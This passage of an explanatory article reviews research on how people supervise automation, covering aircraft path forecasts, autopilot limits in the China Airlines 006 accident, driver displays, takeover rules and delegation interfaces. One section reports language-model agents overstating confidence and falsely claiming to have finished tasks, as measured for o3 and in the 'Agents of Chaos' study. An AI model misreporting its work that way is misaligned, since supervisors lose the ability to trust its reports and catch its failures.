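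The crosses appeared before the aircraft had begun to slow, and some pilots corrected the problem at once. In two cases, pilots overlooked them until the control column shook to warn of a stall. Evans and colleagues think the acceleration cue worked well because pilots already look at that part of the display when they check on the automation. The comparison is rough because it combines two experiments, the acceleration cue came with other new symbols and a synthetic picture of the terrain, and only about five flights used that display without an added voice alert.

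### Vertical situation displays

A vertical situation display shows the flight path from the side, usually below the map, with distance on the horizontal axis and altitude on the vertical axis. French investigators found that the A320 lacked such a view of altitude after the Air Inter crash. At a ground speed of 140 knots, that aircraft's descent of 3,300 feet per minute would have appeared as a slope of about 13 degrees, when the crew expected 3.3 degrees. Boeing designed a vertical situation display as an option for the 737 in 2003, and airlines can now order one on the 777, the 787 and the Airbus A350.

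Many of these displays still show the predicted path as a straight line. Garmin's *VSD Vertical Track Display* (2026) projects the path from the current ground speed and vertical speed for 30 seconds, one minute, two minutes or five minutes ahead, as the pilot chooses.

*Development and Evaluation of a Prototype Electronic Vertical Situation Display* (Vakil, 1996) describes an aircraft display that showed upcoming modes as well as the current one. A magenta line showed the programmed path, and a green line showed the path the aircraft would take under its present settings. Green circles marked planned mode changes, and yellow circles marked reversions that would protect the aircraft from flying too fast or too slowly. The names of future modes moved along a strip at the top, each reaching the current mode's position when it took effect.

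Vakil tested the new display at MIT with eight airline pilots, who monitored the flight while the researcher operated the automation. The pilots also had to keep a drifting bar centred, to make the workload more realistic. Each pilot faced every type of problem with and without the display, in different airspace each time. A third of the flights contained no problem.

| What the pilot had to notice | Average difference with the display | Statistical confidence |
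| --- | --- | --- |
| A climb too steep for the aircraft to keep up its speed | Reported 60.6 seconds sooner | 95% |
| A descent so steep that the aircraft would go too fast | Reported 40.3 seconds sooner | 95% |
| Loss of the radio beam that guides the descent to the runway | Reported 17.2 seconds sooner | 80% |
| A tailwind carrying the aircraft off its programmed path | Reported 4.7 seconds sooner | Not significant |
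| A sudden climb after the flaps came out too early | Reported 0.8 seconds later | Not significant |
| Failure to level off at the selected altitude | 45.8 feet less deviation | Not significant |
| A wrong altitude on the panel | 117.1 feet more deviation | Not significant |

The two large gains came when pilots would otherwise have had to calculate whether the aircraft could do what the controller asked. Pilots with the display called the controller in advance to say that they would miss the restriction, and some could say by how much. Where another instrument already showed the problem directly, they used that instrument. The tailwind case is harder to explain, because the forecast was just as available and only one pilot seemed to use it. Vakil suspected that the others lacked experience with that part of the automation. The evidence comes from only eight volunteers, none of whom had to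 fly the aircraft, but a minute's warning is a large effect.

A later NASA system extends the idea to a routine problem. *Increasing Pilot's Understanding of Future Automation State* (Etherington, Kramer and colleagues) describes an arrival into New York. The computer has planned a descent at 290 knots, followed by a shallower stretch in which the aircraft slows to 250 knots and crosses a waypoint at 11,000 feet. At the start of the descent, the controller asks for 250 knots immediately. The shallow stretch now comes first, so the aircraft drifts above its planned path, and a straight line from its nose indicates that it will cross the waypoint too high. But the descent steepens once the aircraft has slowed, and it reaches the waypoint at the right height without intervention.

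The system calculates that curve for the next five minutes and labels each point where the mode will change. When ten crews from three airlines flew the arrival in a simulator, all the pilots without the forecast extended the speed brakes to return to the planned path. Leaving the automation alone saved 500 pounds of fuel over 8,000 feet of descent. Pilots gave the system usability scores of 81.5 and 85 out of 100, depending on their role, and it did not add to their workload. However, they had already seen the same arrival and the same instruction in a training video, and many still quickly forgot about the forecast when they got busy and went back to using the speed brakes.

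The green line updates as soon as a pilot selects another speed or extends the brakes. This helps only partly with what-if questions, because the pilot has to make the change to see its effect. Boeing's flight management computers do preview route changes, showing the new route as a dashed line that the aircraft follows only after the pilot presses a key to confirm.

### Cars that show their planned path

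Designers of automated cars usually draw the planned path as a coloured ribbon on the road ahead, on a screen or projected onto the windscreen. In *Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations*, Colley, Jansen and colleagues (2026) studied a simulated windscreen display that could show this ribbon, the predicted paths of other vehicles, and symbols for what pedestrians seemed about to do. The display had 16 adjustable settings, such as the ribbon's width and transparency.

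The 74 participants took part online over three days. Some saw no display, some saw an average of eight experts' designs, and some designed their own. For the rest, an algorithm proposed a design and used their ratings to choose the next, for up to 20 rounds. On the second and third days, the algorithm adjusted the display for half of the participants who had one, and the other half kept their design from the first day.

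Ratings on the first day were close across all the conditions, including the one without a display. Over the following days, further adjustment improved every rating: trust, predictability, perceived safety, mental effort, appearance and acceptance. This suggests people benefit from a period of tuning. It is weaker evidence that they can predict what the car will do, because the algorithm was optimising largely the same opinions that the study then measured. Participants were also passengers in a car that needed no supervision. A stricter test would stop the ride before a junction and ask them what the car was about to do.

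Colley and colleagues review an earlier experiment in which showing the car's planned path increased trust, while showing the predicted paths of other road users increased mental effort. Two studies in real vehicles that they review also supported showing the planned path. The car's path is probably also more useful to a supervisor, because it is the one they can change.

### Robots whose movements reveal their goal

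A mobile robot can put its plan into the space around it. In a 2015 experiment, a robotic forklift projected its path and the floor area it would occupy onto the ground, and people responded faster and felt safer. *Evaluating the Impact of Adaptive Extended Reality on Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) describes a headset that draws two paths at once. A green one shows the overall plan around known obstacles, and a blue one shows the next stretch, which the robot keeps recalculating. A person can then tell a brief swerve from a change of destination. (The headset also previews arm movements with a transparent copy of the robot.)

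A robot without a projector can still reveal its goal by the way it moves. In *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) distinguish predictable motion from legible motion, which designers had tended to treat as the same thing. Motion is predictable if it matches what someone who knows the goal would expect. It is legible if someone who does not know the goal can infer it quickly and confidently. If a robot reaches straight for the right-hand one of two bottles standing close together, its motion is predictable, but for most of the way an observer can't tell which bottle it is reaching for. A reach that swings out to the right is less predictable but much more legible, because it shows sooner which bottle is the target.

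Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, turn this into a calculation. They assume that people expect efficient movement, so each possible goal becomes less likely the more effort the robot would have wasted if that were its goal. In their model the probability falls exponentially. If the movement so far would be a detour of one unit for the left bottle and no detour for the right one, the odds are about 2.7 to 1, or 73 per cent, in favour of the right. The legibility of the whole movement is the average probability of the true goal G over time:

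legibility = ∫ P(G | movement up to t) f(t) dt ÷ ∫ f(t) dt

The weight f(t) is larger near the start, because an early clue is worth more than a late one.

To test the model, Dragan and Srinivasa recruited 432 people online to watch videos of a moving dot, a two-armed robot called HERB, or a human arm. Some rated how well a movement matched their expectation. Others stopped the video when they thought they knew the goal, and scored higher the sooner they answered correctly. Legible movements scored 6.75 on average and predictable ones 5.73, against 2.5 for random guessing. The effects on expectation ratings and scores were both small, and HERB's straight reach was no more expected than its curved one. The researchers asked five more people how they thought HERB would reach and got five different answers. One person expected the robot to move one joint at a time, and another thought its hand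 was so large that it would knock over the object it wasn't reaching for.

A simulated restaurant robot in *Legibot* (2024) also moved in ways that helped people predict its destination, which made it somewhat less efficient. These observers had little else to do, and *A Service Robot's Guide to Interacting with Busy Customers* (2025) points out that much of this research assumes people's full attention, which a waiter robot will rarely get.

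### Clutter, fixation and false confidence

Every forecast takes up space on an already full display. Pilots in the NASA study rated the extra clutter as low, but they wanted the mode labels removed from the map and the predicted path kept. The headset removes the transparent robot once the movement is over.

Exaggerated movement has a similar limit. Dragan and Srinivasa showed seven versions of a reach to another 320 recruits, and legibility stopped improving at a moderate curve. In a follow-up with 90 people, those who saw the most extreme curve were less confident about the goal and more likely to believe the robot was heading for neither object. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) recommends that robots move more predictably as uncertainty grows, and that they give way or ask when movement alone cannot make their goal clear.

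A supervisor may also watch the forecast and neglect everything else, as could happen in Vakil's scenario with the wrong altitude. The green line correctly showed where the aircraft would go with the wrong setting, and a pilot had to compare it with the programmed path to see the mistake. Several pilots caught the error by watching their colleague's hand on the knob. The larger deviation with the display may be chance, but it would also be expected if some pilots were watching the line instead of the hand. Short simulator sessions are unlikely to show whether supervisors neglect other information, because people learn to rely on a forecast after it has been right for months.

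A thin, sharp line can also make a forecast look more certain than it is. If the wind differs by 10 knots from the value used in the calculation, an aircraft will be 0.8 nautical miles from its predicted position after five minutes. On a three-degree descent, that is about 260 feet of height. NASA's designers ended the line at five minutes for this reason, although a band that widens with distance would give the pilot more information.

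Showing the automation's uncertainty changes how people behave, but the effects differ between the driving experiments that Colley and colleagues review. In one, people who saw bars indicating how uncertain the automation was trusted it less and took control sooner. In another, a simple face-like symbol for uncertainty increased people's trust and their awareness of the situation.

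## How can automation show the limits of its competence?

A forecast line shows where an aircraft is going, but not how much control the autopilot is using to keep it on that path. The wings look equally level whether the autopilot is using a tenth of its roll control or all of it. The better the autopilot compensates for a disturbance, the less of the disturbance its supervisor sees, so the problem appears suddenly when the autopilot has no more control to apply.

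### China Airlines 006

The China Airlines 747 that Norman discussed is the standard example. The NTSB's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986) uses flight recorder data to trace the minutes before the dive. The aircraft was at 41,000 feet, and the autopilot was holding its height and track. The autopilot could roll the aircraft with the control surfaces on the wings, but it could not use the rudder. At 10:11:10 three engines began to speed up as commanded, while the outermost engine on the right lagged behind. The uneven thrust pulled the aircraft to the right, so the autopilot turned the control wheel to the left. About 90 seconds later the lagging engine failed completely.

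The autopilot could turn the wheel no further than 22.9 degrees:

| Time | Wheel, left of centre | Share of the autopilot's limit | Bank angle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10:12:30 | 7° | 31% | 2° left |
| 10:13:10 | 20° | 87% | 3° left |
| 10:13:43 | 22.9° | 100% | 3° left |
| 10:13:58 | 22.9° | 100% | Level |
| 10:14:33 | 22.9° | 100% | 23° right |
| 10:14:50 | 20°, returning to centre | Autopilot disconnected | 64° right |

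At 10:13:58 the attitude display showed the wings level, but the autopilot had been at its limit for 15 seconds and the aircraft was rolling the wrong way. Its heading had changed by only about four degrees. The one obvious symptom was the falling airspeed, which the captain was watching closely. He disconnected the autopilot to get the nose down faster, and the aircraft rolled over and fell to 9,500 feet before he regained control. Two of the 274 people on board were seriously injured.

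The control wheel showed the growing problem throughout, but the captain did not have his hands on it and did not routinely look at it. The NTSB concluded that the autopilot "effectively masked" the approaching loss of control. It nevertheless named the captain's preoccupation with the engine and his failure to monitor the instruments as the probable cause, and listed over-reliance on the autopilot as a contributing factor.

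Norman's account suggests that the crew ran out of time. The investigators thought the crew had plenty, since more than three minutes passed between the first loss of thrust and the loss of control. The same engine had lost power on two earlier flights, and those crews had coped. The captain's training manual told him to add thrust, trim the rudder until the wheel was roughly centred, and then disconnect the autopilot. Both views can be right, because three minutes is ample if the crew knows the autopilot is reaching the limit of its control, but very little otherwise. The NTSB called for better training in crew coordination but recommended no change to the autopilot or its displays. That seems a missed opportunity, because the flight recorder had measured exactly what the crew needed to know.

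### "Bark before bite"

American guidance now addresses this problem directly. Paragraph 45.d of the FAA circular on flight guidance systems, headed "bark before bite", describes autopilots that worked normally at the limit of their authority for long periods while their crews were unaware of the danger. It asks manufacturers to consider an alert in three situations:

- The autopilot is holding a sustained roll command, perhaps because of ice on one wing, unbalanced fuel or uneven thrust.
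- It is holding a sustained pitch command, for example because the automatic trim has failed.
- The aircraft has gone beyond the bank or pitch angles that the autopilot is designed to respect.

Both the China Airlines flight and the leaking jet in Norman's other example would have met the first condition.

The autopilot has to alert the crew before it disengages, because disengaging removes the force that was countering the disturbance. An aircraft that needed 20 degrees of left wheel to fly level will start rolling right as soon as the wheel returns to centre. A pilot who has both hands off the controls and expects a stable aircraft then has to notice the roll, work out its direction and correct it while the bank increases. The FAA would prefer the autopilot to stay engaged when the aircraft is badly out of trim. If it must disconnect itself, the alert should come early enough for the crew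 to take hold of the controls and disconnect it themselves.

The circular lets the manufacturer decide how large a command must be, and how long it must last, before the alert sounds, but warns against thresholds that would make the alert a nuisance. On the China Airlines flight, an alert at 20 degrees would have come about 33 seconds before the autopilot reached its limit and 100 seconds before the captain disconnected it. An alert at 7 degrees would have come 40 seconds earlier, but it would also have sounded on flights where the autopilot was handling a small imbalance well.

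### Why most alarms for rare events are false

Nuisance alarms are hard to avoid when the event is rare. Suppose a warning catches 95 per cent of the occasions when an automated system reaches its limit, and sounds falsely in 5 per cent of all other periods. Suppose also that the system reaches its limit in one period out of 1,000. The share of warnings that are right is

p × h ÷ (p × h + (1 − p) × f)

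where p is the frequency of the event, h the share of events caught and f the false alarm rate. In 1,000 periods the warning sounds correctly 0.95 times on average and falsely 49.95 times (999 × 0.05), so it is right 1.9 per cent of the time. Someone who ignored every warning would make the correct choice 98 times out of 100, and would probably learn to do so.

Detecting every event raises the share of alarms that are true to only 2.0 per cent, whereas cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1 per cent raises it to 49 per cent. Designers usually cut the rate by setting a higher threshold or waiting until the condition has lasted longer, but both delay warnings of real danger.

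With a continuous display of the remaining margin, the designer does not have to choose one alarm threshold for every situation. On the China Airlines flight, a bar showing how much of the autopilot's roll control was in use would have gone from 31 to 87 per cent in 40 seconds. A pilot could have noticed the change well before any sensible alarm point, and could also have ignored a steady 31 per cent on another day. But the captain overlooked the attitude display directly beside the airspeed indicator he was staring at, and he might have overlooked a bar as well. A supervisor whose attention is elsewhere still needs an alarm.

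### Cruise control that shows its braking limit

Many owners don't know the limits of their adaptive cruise control. It can brake only gently, and older systems may not react to stationary vehicles. In a study of early adopters for the US road safety agency NHTSA, only two participants knew that their car's system did not detect stopped vehicles.

Seppelt and Lee (2006), in *Making adaptive cruise control (ACC) limits visible*, tested a continuous display of ACC's limits on 24 drivers in a simulator. A yellow shape on a small dashboard screen showed the driver's distance and speed relative to the car in front. It moved down as the gap shrank, grew taller as the time to collision fell, and widened as the difference in speed increased. The shape was a triangle, like a "give way" sign, when the driver was closing in, and a trapezoid when the other car was pulling away. Fixed dashed lines marked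 the system's maximum braking of 0.28 g, about a third of the car's full braking power. If the shape crossed the lines, the driver had to brake.

One group of drivers had the display and the other did not. Each driver completed four 20-minute drives, two of them with cruise control available. On one of these two, dense traffic made the car in front brake harder than the system could match. On the other, rain stopped the radar from working for up to five seconds at a time, and the car sped up as if the road were clear. Each of these two drives could produce 44 such failures.

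In traffic, drivers with the display braked more often and reacted about equally fast however severe the failure was, while those without it reacted more slowly as the failures got worse. All five collisions happened without the display. Drivers with the display also answered questions on an unrelated listening task faster and no less accurately. In the rain, they took 2.9 seconds, compared with 4.1 for drivers without it. This counts against the objection that a continuous display must distract drivers from the road.

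In the rain, the display did not improve drivers' responses to the failures. The designers had made the shape fade from yellow to grey as the radar became less reliable, and freeze when it lost the car ahead. Seppelt and Lee think the fading made the freezing harder to see. Drivers also tended to switch cruise control off in the rain, so they experienced few failures. A display can only show the margin as accurately as its sensor measures it, and a blinded radar cannot measure it.

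Five collisions is a small number, and 44 failures in 20 minutes would keep drivers alert. The researchers suspect that the display would help more on real roads, where failures are rare and drivers become inattentive. That is plausible, but drivers might also stop looking at the display if failures are rare.

The experiment also lacked a comparison with ordinary warnings. Seppelt and Lee (2019) later made that comparison in *Keeping the driver in the loop*, using 48 drivers in a simulator. Drivers with continuous feedback relied on cruise control more appropriately than those with discrete warnings, took over more often before a failure became serious, and understood the system better. In a second experiment, a display combining visuals and sound did better than either alone. Sound reaches a driver who is looking at something else, which partly answers the objection about the overlooked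 bar.

### Showing uncertainty

Sometimes a car cannot calculate a margin but can estimate how reliable its sensors are. Helldin and colleagues (2013) tested uncertainty bars with 59 Swedish drivers in a simulated snowfall. The seven bars indicated how well the car could still drive itself. Drivers who saw them took control sooner but also spent more time looking away from the road, apparently because they could judge from the bars when it was safe to do so.

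In *Improving the Driver–Automation Interaction*, Beller and colleagues (2013) tested a face-like symbol that appeared when the automation was uncertain. Some drivers saw the symbol and others did not, and all of them drove with both a more and a less reliable system while doing other tasks. When the automation failed, drivers who had the symbol had more time left to avoid a collision. They also knew more about the system's fallibility.

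Kunze (2019), in *Automation transparency*, also found that drivers took over more safely when they could see the system's uncertainty, and that their eye movements varied with the level of uncertainty. But the visual display significantly increased their workload and interfered with their other tasks, whereas Helldin's drivers had become freer to do other things. The designs differed, so the results don't directly contradict each other. Seven bars that a driver can take in at a glance may demand less attention than a display that has to be read.

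### Takeover requests in automated cars

A manufacturer can also define the limits in advance. The car industry calls an automated car's operating envelope its operational design domain. It might include motorways with a central barrier, speeds up to 130 km/h, daylight and dry weather. The car has to recognise when it is about to leave these conditions, and then hand over to the driver or stop.

Regulation 157 on automated lane keeping (United Nations, 2020), in force since January 2021, sets rules for such handovers. It covers cars that drive themselves on motorway-type roads while the driver does something else but remains available. The first version allowed speeds of up to 60 km/h. Later amendments raised the limit to 130 km/h and permitted lane changes.

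The regulation calls the takeover request a "transition demand". If the car will have to hand over control at a point known in advance, such as the end of the motorway, it must make the demand early enough to stop safely before that point without the driver's help. For an unexpected event, it must make the demand as soon as it detects the problem. The car keeps driving in the meantime. Within four seconds of the demand, it must escalate the warning and include a vibration or similar signal that the driver can feel. If the driver has not taken over ten seconds after the demand, the car may begin an emergency stop of its own. It may do so sooner if there is a severe failure.

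At 130 km/h a car covers 361 metres in ten seconds. Braking at 4 metres per second squared, the firmest braking the regulation normally intends for this manoeuvre, takes another 163 metres. The demand must therefore come at least 524 metres before the motorway ends, or 19 seconds before the car comes to rest. This is a much stronger form of "bark before bite", because the automation must stay competent throughout the warning and then stop the car if nobody responds.

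The scheme depends on the car recognising the limit. The car can use a map to find where the motorway ends, but it gets no signal when a sensor begins to miss things. One way to deal with this is to narrow the permitted conditions. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a Supplement 4 to the 01 series of amendments* (2025), which the UN's vehicle forum has adopted, allows regular lane changes only on roads where the system can judge and handle the speed of approaching traffic.

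In June 2026 the forum also approved the first global rules for fully automated driving (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). These will become Regulation 185. A further proposed amendment would exempt a lane-keeping system from Regulation 157 if it already has approval under the new rules (GlobalAutoRegs, *Proposal for a Supplement 5 to the 01 series of amendments*, 2026). More changes to Regulation 157 are due for a vote in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

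### Do language-model agents know their limits?

A language-model agent has no equivalent of the 22.9-degree wheel. Nobody can list in advance the conditions under which it will work, because it may fix one software fault and fail at another that looks just like it. Its supervisor depends largely on the agent's own reports of how confident it is, whether it needs more information, and whether it has finished the job.

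An agent's stated confidence can be useful in two ways. It is calibrated if, for example, the agent succeeds at about 80 per cent of the tasks it gives an 80 per cent chance of success. It discriminates if the agent gives higher figures to the tasks it will complete than to those it will fail. An agent that gives easy tasks a 95 per cent chance and hopeless ones 85 per cent is badly calibrated, but its supervisor could still use the ranking to decide what to check first.

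Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models to predict their own success. Every model was overconfident, though most were better than chance at telling which tasks they would complete. On tasks with many steps, several leading models became more overconfident as they went on, whereas a supervisor would expect an agent to learn from its difficulties. Newer and larger models were not generally better at telling which tasks they would complete, although the Claude models did improve.

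One cause may lie in how developers score models. Kalai and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, point out that most tests give one point for a right answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Even a guess with a 10 per cent chance of being right then has a higher expected score than an admission of ignorance. They propose announcing a confidence threshold t and deducting t ÷ (1 − t) points for each error. With a probability p of being right, answering is worthwhile only if

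p − (1 − p) × t ÷ (1 − t) > 0

which simplifies to p > t. At a threshold of 90 per cent, an error costs nine points, so a model should answer only when it is more than 90 per cent sure.

Alongside that paper, OpenAI published results for two of its models on a test of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered 24 per cent correctly and 75 per cent wrongly, and declined to answer 1 per cent. The newer GPT-5-thinking-mini answered 22 per cent correctly and 26 per cent wrongly, and declined 52 per cent. Scoring only correct answers would rank the older model first, but a supervisor would be much better off with the newer one because it gave far fewer wrong answers.

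An agent can also show that it has reached a limit by asking a question. In *Interactive Agents to Overcome Ambiguity in Software Engineering*, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2025) removed important details from descriptions of software faults and let agents ask a simulated user for them. Asking improved performance by up to 74 per cent over working without interaction. But the models had trouble telling incomplete descriptions from complete ones, and they usually didn't ask unless explicitly encouraged to.

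An agent that continues when it cannot do part of a task may hide that failure in its final report, much as an autopilot can silently compensate for a problem. When OpenAI introduced GPT-5 in August 2025, it described a test that removed the images from questions about images. Its earlier model o3 still gave confident answers about the missing images 86.7 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for GPT-5. In a sample representative of ordinary ChatGPT use, OpenAI found deceptive responses, including false claims to have completed a task, in 4.8 per cent of o3's answers and 2.1 per cent of GPT-5's.

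These models are now more than a year old, and the improvement between them shows that developers can train models to be more candid. But agents still made false reports in 2026. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira et al., 2026) describes two weeks in which 20 researchers worked with, and sometimes against, agents that had their own email accounts and could run commands on a computer. In several cases, an agent reported that it had completed a task when the state of the system showed otherwise. The researchers discovered this by checking the system itself, as the China Airlines crew could have checked the control wheel.

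## At what level should people redirect automation?

A supervisor with only an off switch must either leave the whole job to the agent or take over all of it, often at the worst moment. When an airliner is landing in thick fog, flying by hand may not be an option. Olson (2001) points out in *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* that the crew must then correct the automation by giving it further instructions.

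Pilots seem to find reprogramming the automation harder than switching it off. Olson cites a study of pilots of computerised airliners in which more than 75 per cent of the reported problems with overriding the automation were with reprogramming it, not with taking manual control.

### Six levels of direction

A supervisor can direct an agent at any level from the purpose of the whole job down to a single movement. One of the scenarios in Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, makes a good example. An airliner is 19 minutes into a flight from Albuquerque to New Orleans when its crew notices a thunderstorm near Dallas. Going south of the storm takes three minutes longer than going north and burns 368 pounds more fuel, about 2 per cent. But the storm is drifting north-east. The crew might respond at any of these levels:

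| Level | Possible instruction | Effort | Possible side effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Goal | Reach New Orleans on the least fuel | One instruction | The computer goes north, the way the storm is drifting |
| Constraint or policy | Avoid all forecast rain and turbulence | A few settings | The route fits the forecast but passes too close if the forecast is wrong |
| Plan | Go south through these waypoints | Choosing and checking each waypoint | The new route may erase settings attached to the old one |
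| Parameter | Steer 20 degrees further right | One turn of a knob | The aircraft keeps that heading after it has passed the storm |
| Single action | Fly one holding circuit, then continue | One command each time | The delay burns fuel, and the route still leads to the storm |
| Stop | Disconnect the autopilot | One button | The crew has to fly by hand while choosing a route |

A pilot can order a heading change or disconnect the automation in a second, but the crew then has more work to do. Giving the computer a goal saves that work but lets it choose the route. In the experiment, 10 of the 30 pilots who faced this storm chose to go south, so a computer told only to save fuel would have overridden a third of them.

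When people redirect automation by changing its plan, they can easily miss the side effects. When a pilot selects a different landing runway, some flight management computers delete every altitude restriction on the approach. Olson explains that the designers expected pilots who changed runways to be landing from the opposite direction, which would make the old restrictions useless. A pilot who is switching to a parallel runway still has to obey them, and often doesn't notice the deletion.

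The same levels apply to a delivery robot, except that stopping is a more useful option. A robot can stand still on the pavement while someone works out what to do, but it can't safely stop halfway across a road.

### Calling a play

Sports teams save effort by agreeing on plays in advance. In American football's "Hail Mary" pass, several players run as far downfield as they can and the quarterback throws to one of them. The captain can call the play in two words and leave the details to the players, or can also tell four particular players which patterns to run.

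In *Designing flexible interaction between humans and automation*, Miller and Parasuraman (2007) propose delegation interfaces in which the supervisor and the machine share a model of the work that divides each task into smaller ones. The supervisor can hand over a whole task or specify its smaller tasks in as much detail as the situation demands.

Miller's *Delegation Architectures* describes a prototype for planning the missions of uncrewed combat aircraft, in which operators choose how much detail to specify. The operator first picks a play such as "airfield denial", which means putting an enemy airfield out of use. The system's template for this play is to fly in, attack and fly out. The operator must add a target, a home base, a staging point and a rendezvous point, and can then press "Finish Plan" to have the software fill in the rest. That takes as few as five selections. An operator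 who wants more control can open the "fly in" task and specify, say, a formation or an altitude. If the instructions can't be met, for example because the target is beyond the aircraft's fuel range, the software reports this.

People can give each other brief instructions because they share a lot of unstated knowledge. Miller (2014), in *Trust and Delegation*, observes that a football captain never has to tell players not to shoot their opponents. Machines lack most of this background, so designers have to supply the important parts. Miller suggests, for example, that a play that would run an aircraft's fuel down to the minimum should trigger a warning before it starts. Miller also accepts that delegating to a poorly trained subordinate can create more work than it saves.

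*A flexible delegation-type interface enhances system performance in human supervision* (Parasuraman, Galster and colleagues, 2005) reports three experiments that tested a simple playbook in a simulated game called RoboFlag. Each participant supervised up to eight robots that tried to capture the flag of an opposing team of the same size. Participants directed the robots by calling plays, setting waypoints by hand, or both.

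- In the first experiment, the opponent was unpredictably offensive or defensive. The delegation interface raised the success rate and shortened the missions.
- In the second, participants performed best when they could use both plays and waypoints, although their workload rose slightly.
- The third compared eight interfaces, which differed in how abstract an instruction could be and whether a play could go to one robot or several. Flexible interfaces gave better results with four robots, but not with eight.

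The benefit disappeared with eight robots, which matters because the main reason for wanting plays is to supervise many machines. Perhaps an operator with eight robots can't spare the attention to choose a level. If so, a few well-designed plays would serve that operator better than a wide choice of levels.

### Policies

A play covers one job, whereas a policy is a standing rule for situations that the supervisor may not have foreseen. Miller describes a system for allocating scarce communications capacity on a battlefield. A commander might set a rule that gives any request for weather information an importance of 0.2, and a narrower rule that gives such a request 0.8 if it serves a reconnaissance task and uses a particular satellite. The system checks the narrowest rules first and applies the first match. If it checked the broader rule first, the reconnaissance request would score only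 0.2.

Senior commanders can have policies too. Suppose the commander nearest to a request rates it 0.9. The next one up rates it 0.5 and chooses to replace subordinates' ratings, and the top commander rates it 0.7 and chooses to average. The request ends up at 0.6, the mean of 0.5 and 0.7. None of the three commanders picked that number, and a unit that wants to know why its data are late would have to trace the rules through all three levels.

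A policy can also set hard limits. If a separate program checks each action before it takes effect, a supervisor can tighten the limits at any time without changing the agent's code or relying on the agent to comply. A city could use hard limits to keep delivery robots out of a square during a market, although the robots might then all crowd into the same side street. Limits can also be quicker to give than routes. Dekker and Woods, in *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, report that air traffic controllers found it easier to tell aircraft in general where not to go than to tell each one where to go.

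### What pilots agree to

At any of these levels, the designer must also decide whether the agent acts only after a person agrees (management by consent) or acts unless a person objects (management by exception). *Automation management strategies*, a survey of 206 airline pilots, found a strong preference for consent, mainly because pilots wanted to keep control. They leaned more towards exception when time was short, their workload was heavy or the task was less critical.

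Consent gives pilots control only if they can tell what they are agreeing to. In *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, Olson and Sarter (2001) tested this with 30 Boeing 757 pilots, who each flew eight simulated descents while responding to clearances from air traffic control. Every descent contained a conflict. In some, the clearance was faulty. *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems* (Olson and Sarter, 1999) gives the example of an instruction to descend to an altitude above the aircraft. In others, the automation carried out the clearance inappropriately, doing less than the pilot expected, more than expected, or something different.

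Pilots often missed the conflict and let the automation go ahead, especially under time pressure. They were particularly poor at noticing when the automation carried out the clearance inappropriately, most of all when it did more than they expected. The deleted altitude restrictions are an example. A pilot who has asked for a new runway will probably check that the new runway is there, but has no reason to check the altitudes.

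Olson and Sarter blame a combination of poor feedback and pilots' difficulty in predicting what the system would do. Olson (1999), in *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems*, adds that pilots detected fewer conflicts when they had high trust in air traffic control or low trust in the automation. The effect of low trust is surprising because one would expect a distrustful pilot to check more carefully.

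Making consent easier can make it less informed. In a 1999 simulator study that Olson describes, one system loaded clearances into the flight computer automatically. Pilots who used it were less likely to notice a clearance to "descend" to a higher altitude. When the aircraft climbed, they were slow to intervene, and some tried to troubleshoot an autopilot they thought was faulty. A better request for consent would list the changes the pilot did not ask for, such as "deletes four altitude restrictions". Approval prompts from software agents need the same kind of list.

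### When to step in

Under management by exception, supervisors don't have to handle these requests, but they must judge when to intervene. Dekker and Woods studied that judgement with four air traffic controllers, a pilot and a flight dispatcher. They gave the group the rules of a proposed system in which aircraft would choose their own routes and keep their own distance from one another, and controllers would step in only when necessary. The group then saw a radar picture in which an aircraft lost its radio and its altitude reporting just after starting a climb, with a stream of rush-hour traffic about to cross its path.

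One controller wanted to take charge of all the incoming aircraft at once, but another said this would be "a mad scramble". Asking every pilot to announce each manoeuvre would have flooded the controllers with messages. Taking control of only the nearest aircraft would have put two sets of rules in the same airspace. The controllers could not issue a useful warning either, because nobody knew what the silent aircraft would do. They agreed on none of these and in effect left the problem to the pilots.

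Dekker and Woods call the choice of when to intervene a double bind. A controller who intervenes early has little evidence of trouble and doesn't know which aircraft it will affect, so has to restrict many of them. Waiting brings better evidence but leaves time to instruct only a few aircraft, and the controller has to take over while the situation is getting worse. Practice may not help much, because intervening early also removes the evidence of whether it was needed. An automatic alarm doesn't solve the problem, because whoever sets its threshold faces the same choice.

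The study involved only a handful of people using unfamiliar rules, so it cannot show how often controllers would fail. But the participants worked with still pictures and no time limit, which should have made the problem easier than it would be at work.

Designers can also combine the two arrangements. For crews who supervise uncrewed naval boats, *Designing by Degree* (van Tuijn, van Dijk and colleagues, 2026) proposes that routine manoeuvres go ahead automatically, while safety-critical actions wait for approval or for a visible countdown to run out. The countdown undermines the approval step, because a safety-critical action will go ahead without anyone's consent if the supervisor is busy with another boat.

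### When the computer suggests first

An agent that proposes a plan and waits for an answer can still influence the decision. Layton and colleagues gave three groups of ten airline pilots different versions of a flight-planning system. In the sketching version, pilots drew a route one waypoint at a time and the computer calculated the fuel, times and altitudes. The constraint version added a tool that found the shortest route within limits the pilot set for turbulence and rain. The automatic version had both tools and also suggested a route as soon as it detected a problem.

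In one case, a line of storms blocked the way from Portland to the Chicago area. Nine of the ten pilots with each of the two more automated versions took the computer's northern route. Only two of the ten who sketched chose that route, while six went further north to leave more room. None of the 20 pilots with the more automated versions worked out a southern route for comparison, but four of the ten who sketched explored both directions. Pilots who drew the northern route had to zoom in and choose each leg, which showed them how close the shorter route came to the storm. Those with the more automated versions mostly looked at the finished line on a national map and thought it looked fine.

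Both routes were acceptable that time. On a later flight, from Cheyenne to San Antonio, the computer treated the forecast as certain and suggested a poor route between two severe storms. Four of the ten pilots with automatic suggestions took it, compared with three who had the constraint tool and one who sketched. With groups this small, the gap between four and one could easily be chance, but it fits the clearer result from the earlier flight.

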